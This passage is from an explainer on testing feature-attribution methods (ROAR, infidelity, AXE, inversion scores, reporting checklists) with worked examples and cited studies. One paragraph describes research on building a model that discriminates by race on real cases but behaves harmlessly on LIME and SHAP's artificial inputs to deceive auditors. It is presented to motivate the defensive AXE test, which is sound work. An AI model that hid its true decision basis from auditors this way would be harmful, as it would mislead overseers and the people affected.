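A hidden variable can lead even a careful doctor to draw the wrong causal graph. Suppose an unrecorded condition raises glucose by 40 and always causes another disease, which doesn't affect glucose. The records would look the same as the diabetes records. A doctor who knows that this disease doesn't raise glucose might draw the arrow from glucose to the disease, which recreates the chain.

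Deleting the smoking column from the simulation makes Causal SHAP give coffee a score again. Among people with the same stress level, each extra unit of coffee then goes with about 0.9 more units of cancer risk, because heavy coffee drinkers smoke more. The PC algorithm can't remove the link between coffee and risk, since no recorded variable accounts for it. Coffee causes the risk in half of the graphs that fit the remaining data, so Causal SHAP gives it a causal weight, which produces the score. Ng and colleagues plan to switch to an algorithm that allows for hidden variables and to combine several possible graphs instead of relying on one.

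## How to test an explanation before relying on it

Tests that need only the model and some data can catch many errors in an explanation, but running the model again can't reveal a hidden cause. Each test checks a particular claim, and passing it is weak evidence for any other claim.

### Deleting features and retraining

A common test of faithfulness deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much worse the model does. For images, the tester:

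1. ranks the pixels by their scores;
2. replaces the top 10% with a filler such as grey;
3. runs the model on the altered images and records its accuracy;
4. repeats this with the top 20%, 30% and so on, and again with the pixels in random order.

A deletion test removes the pixels that the explanation ranks highest first. If the ranking is faithful, accuracy should fall faster than when pixels are removed in random order. An insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so the output for the predicted class should rise quickly if the ranking is faithful. Sarpong and Commey point out that both results depend on what is used in place of the missing pixels.

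A half-grey photograph is also unlike anything in the training data, so the model may fail because the picture is strange rather than because the missing pixels mattered. Sara Hooker and others proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to address this. The tester deletes the top-ranked features from every training and test case, trains a new model on what remains, and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained after random deletions. Because the new model has seen grey patches in training, their unfamiliarity no longer explains a drop in accuracy. The tester has to train a new model for each fraction of features deleted.

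The lung model shows how the two versions differ. Its error is zero when it has all its features. The table gives its average squared error after removing one feature. In the deletion version, removing a feature means setting it to its average, which is 0.

| Feature removed | Error of the same model | Error of the best retrained model | Associated with severity by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | 1 | 0 | yes |
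| Watermark | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Blood test | 2 | 1 | yes |
| Temperature | 1 | 0.5 | no |
| Insurance form | 0 | 0 | yes |

Removing the laboratory temperature makes both models less accurate, even though temperature is only a suppressor. A loss of accuracy therefore proves that a feature was useful to the model, but not that it is associated with the target.

The row for dust shows a limit of retraining. The new model loses no accuracy when dust is removed, because it can switch to the insurance form. ROAR therefore tests whether the remaining features are enough to predict accurately, not which features the original model used.

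A correct explanation can also fail ROAR. If the tester deletes exactly the pixels of a handwritten 7, the hole has the shape of a 7, and the new model can learn to recognize the digit from that shape.

### Tests that use only real cases

Other tests make small random changes to the input and check whether the scores predict the result. Sarpong and Commey describe one called infidelity:

$$E_I\Big[\big(I \cdot \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

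Here $I$ is the random change, $I \cdot \phi$ is the change in output that the scores predict, and the inner bracket is the actual change in output. The result depends on the size of $I$. The gradient of the rippled function does well on this test for tiny changes and badly for larger ones.

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tests favour whichever explanation method makes the same assumptions as the test. If the changes to the input follow a normal distribution and the test squares the errors, the explanation that scores best is a version of LIME. As the changes shrink, it becomes the gradient.

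Testing an explanation matters most when someone wants to deceive an auditor. Dylan Slack and others showed how to build a model that uses a protected attribute, such as race, to make decisions about real people but switches to a harmless feature for the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create. The explanations then attribute the model's decisions to the harmless feature. A test that also relies on artificial inputs can miss the deception for the same reason.

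Rawal and colleagues propose a test called AXE, which uses only real cases from a table of data:

1. Take the top $n$ features from the explanation of one case.
2. Find the $k$ cases most similar to it on those features alone.
3. Let the model's predictions for those neighbours vote on its prediction for this case.
4. Repeat for every case and report how often the vote is right.

AXE was tested on ten manipulated models built from data on credit, reoffending and crime. In all ten cases, it scored the true explanations, which named the protected attribute, higher than the false ones, which named a harmless attribute. In one of the models built on COMPAS data, for example, explanations that named race scored 0.99 and those that named the harmless attribute scored 0.74. A test that changes the top feature and measures how much the output changes failed in three of the ten cases, and one that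 changes the unimportant features failed in seven.

AXE also has a weakness, because it rewards any feature that predicts the model's output among real cases, even one the model doesn't use. The insurance form would score as well as the dust entry that the model uses. A lender who discriminates by sex could name a feature that correlates almost perfectly with sex, and that feature would score almost as well as sex itself. With $n = 1$, AXE would also give both coins in the two-coin example low scores, since neither predicts the output alone.

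### Agreement between methods

People often run several methods and trust a result when the methods agree. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Satyapriya Krishna and others that found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, across six methods and four tasks. Before treating a disagreement as real, they recommend checking whether the methods explain different outputs, group the features differently, use different baselines or have too few samples.

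Explanation methods can also agree because they amount to the same calculation. On a linear model, integrated gradients, gradient times input, and SHAP with independent features give identical scores if they all measure from the average case, so three matching bar charts count as only one piece of evidence.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared agreement between methods with measured effects. They ran film-review sentences through GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite its activations in terms of 32,768 dictionary items. They then trained two probes to predict from these items whether a sentence was positive. A linear probe got 76% right, and a small neural network that used 116 of the items got 74% right.

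The attribution methods scored each item's importance to a probe. Xie and Al-Moubayed then raised the activation of one item at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much this changed GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. For the neural probe, the rank correlations between SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. The next table shows how well the scores matched the measured effects across the 116 items. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

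| Probe | Scores | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP and both gradient methods (identical) | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural | Integrated gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural | Gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The correction was the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, set to limit the expected share of false findings among significant results to 5%. Xie and Al-Moubayed count four significant results out of eight for the linear probe, but three of those four are the same number, produced by three identical methods. For the neural probe, two of seven results remained significant.

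They also repeated the analysis on ten random draws of 20 items, and none of the 150 tests was significant after correction. This adds little, because with 20 items a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be significant even without correction, so these draws had little chance of confirming a correlation of 0.26.

A flaw in the averaging probably explains the poor results for direction. For the linear probe, an item's average score equals its weight times the difference between its average activation in 2,000 test sentences and in 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same data, so the expected difference is zero and its sign is random. All three methods used the same 100 background sentences, so they shared a sampling error that can make them agree even when they are wrong. Scores for single sentences avoid this problem. Among active items, they followed the direction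 of the effect, but only weakly (0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural one).

The scores explain the probes, while the interventions measure GPT-2 itself. SHAP was exact for the linear probe, so its scores described that probe accurately regardless of what GPT-2 did. The low correlations are evidence against the more interesting claim that these items drive GPT-2's behaviour. Agreement between methods did not help test that claim.

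### Explanations inferred from the output

In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) suspect that explanation methods sometimes work backwards from the model's output, crediting features because they correlate with it, not because they produced it. They call this explanatory inversion.

One way to test an explanation method is to train a model on data in which some features are pure noise, then make one of these features follow the outcome only at test time. In one experiment, the test data were pictures of circles and squares, and every square had a bright pixel in its corner. In another, test sentences that contained "apple" or "banana" usually had "peach" inserted as well. The models had no chance to learn these cues, so a good explanation should ignore them.

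Their inversion score combines two quantities:

$$\text{IS} = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 + (1 - F)^2}{2}}$$

$R$ is the correlation between changes in a feature's score and changes in the output when someone alters the feature. $F$ measures how strongly the features with high scores affect the output. An explanation method's score ranges from 0% (best) to 100% (worst). With the added cue, SHAP's score rose from 24% to 38% on a random forest and from 46% to 63% on an image network. When the outcome was the sum of two features, the score stayed below 2% with or without the cue.

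Tan and colleagues conclude that LIME, SHAP and the other methods they tested are prone to inversion, but their results suggest another reading. One of the methods was occlusion, which scores a feature by how much covering it changes the output, so it can't credit a feature that the model ignores. In their example charts for the tabular data, the added cue gained importance under all four methods, including occlusion. The model's output must therefore have depended on the cue to some extent, perhaps through a chance pattern that the model learned from the noise, so at least part of the importance given to the cue was correct.

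The score is also doubtful. The formula treats a high $R$ as bad, but the text defining $R$ describes a high value as a sign of less inversion. A faithful attribution often should change with the output, as gradient times input does for $f(x) = x^2$.

The proposed repair, Reproduce-by-Poking, alters each feature slightly without changing the prediction and reduces the scores that change most. It lowered the inversion score for SHAP on the random forest from 24% to 14%. It also reduced the harm done by the added cue by 1.8 percentage points on average, although the harm increased in 4 of the 15 combinations of model and method. The repair would not correct a wrong score that stays the same under small changes.

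The experiment would be more convincing if the cue were also changed and the model rerun to confirm that the output stays the same. Any explanation that attributed the output even partly to the cue would then definitely be wrong.

### Data with a known answer

Testers who generate their own data know which features are informative, so they can count false attributions directly, as *XAI-TRIS* did for suppressors. A failure on such data is a counterexample to any general claim that the method is reliable, but a success may not carry over to data generated in other ways.

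A model may ignore an informative feature, so knowing the data is not enough to know which features the model uses. For text classifiers, Jasmijn Bastings and others insert a word that reveals the label, verify that the trained model uses it, and only then check whether attribution methods rank it near the top.

Even a simple model may not have a single correct explanation. Some benchmarks treat a linear model's coefficients as the correct explanation for every input, and Rawal and colleagues object that this ignores the input. For the model $2a + b$, where both features average 1, SHAP gives $a$ a score of 0 and $b$ a score of 4 at the input (1, 5). A benchmark based on the coefficients would mark this ranking as wrong, although it correctly explains why the output is above average.

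Known answers can also show whether a test can detect anything. Xie and Al-Moubayed added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to neutral sentences, or deleted the only emotional word from a sentence. They checked whether the attribution scores identified the dictionary items whose activation had changed. The AUROC was 0.79 for insertions but 0.52 for deletions, barely better than guessing. They suggest that a deletion changes many items, each too little to notice.

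The position of the edit may also matter, because the added clause came at the end of the sentence, where the researchers read the activations, while a deleted word could be anywhere. The good result for insertions may therefore not hold for emotional words in the middle of a real review.

Artificial data generally has the weakness that its designer chooses the noise, the correlations and how visible the signal is, while real records contain confounders that nobody wrote down. Planting a cue in real X-rays, as Adebayo and colleagues did, makes the test more realistic, but a planted cue may still be easier to find than a natural one.

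### What to report

Readers can judge a test only if the study reports what it computed. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions. The right-hand column summarizes one of their examples, a credit risk model.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and the output explained | Boosted trees; probability of default for one applicant |
| 2. Features, grouping and display | 14 columns of the credit data |
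| 3. Baseline | 1,000 cases from the training data |
| 4. Meaning of an unknown feature | Marginal rule |
| 5. Path or sampling scheme | TreeSHAP, an exact algorithm for trees |
| 6. Mathematical guarantees | Scores add up to the difference from the baseline, among others |
| 7. Approximation error and seeds | Exact, no sampling error |
| 8. Randomisation test | Similarity to scores from a randomised model below 0.1 |
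| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| 10. Known failure modes | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

The scores in the example have some sampling error. The algorithm is exact for the 1,000 background cases, but a different 1,000 would give slightly different scores. The example also includes a measure of faithfulness but not of stability, and both are required under the ninth item.

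Sarpong and Commey's proposed checklist also has no separate item for the claim the scores are meant to support. Two research teams could give identical answers to all ten items, even if one used the scores to debug a model and the other used them to recommend a treatment. If each team also stated whether its claim was about the model, an association or a cause, readers would know which tests to look for.

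### Which test for which error

| Source of error | Test that exposes it | What the test leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling in LIME or SHAP | Rerun with new seeds and measure the noise floor | Errors that are the same in every run |
| Arbitrary baseline or encoding | Recompute with another baseline or shifted inputs | Which baseline suits the user's question |
| Chance patterns in the data | Check the feature on new cases | Whether a lasting association is causal |
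| Equally accurate models that disagree | Retrain with other seeds and model types | Chance patterns that all the models share |
| A probe that finds structure in any network | Repeat the analysis on randomised networks | Whether the model uses what the probe reads |
| A map that follows the image | Randomise the model's weights | Whether a map that changes is correct |
| A ranking that doesn't match the model | Delete the top features, with random deletion for comparison | Whether the features are associated with the target |
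| A suppressor mistaken for a signal | Compare each score with the feature's correlation with the target | Features that are informative only in combination |
| A missed or invented shortcut | Change the suspected cue and rerun the model | Cues that nobody suspects |
| Misleading behaviour on artificial inputs | AXE, which uses only real cases | Whether the model reads the feature or something correlated with it |
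| An association mistaken for a cause | A randomised trial of the proposed action | Effects of other actions and in other populations |
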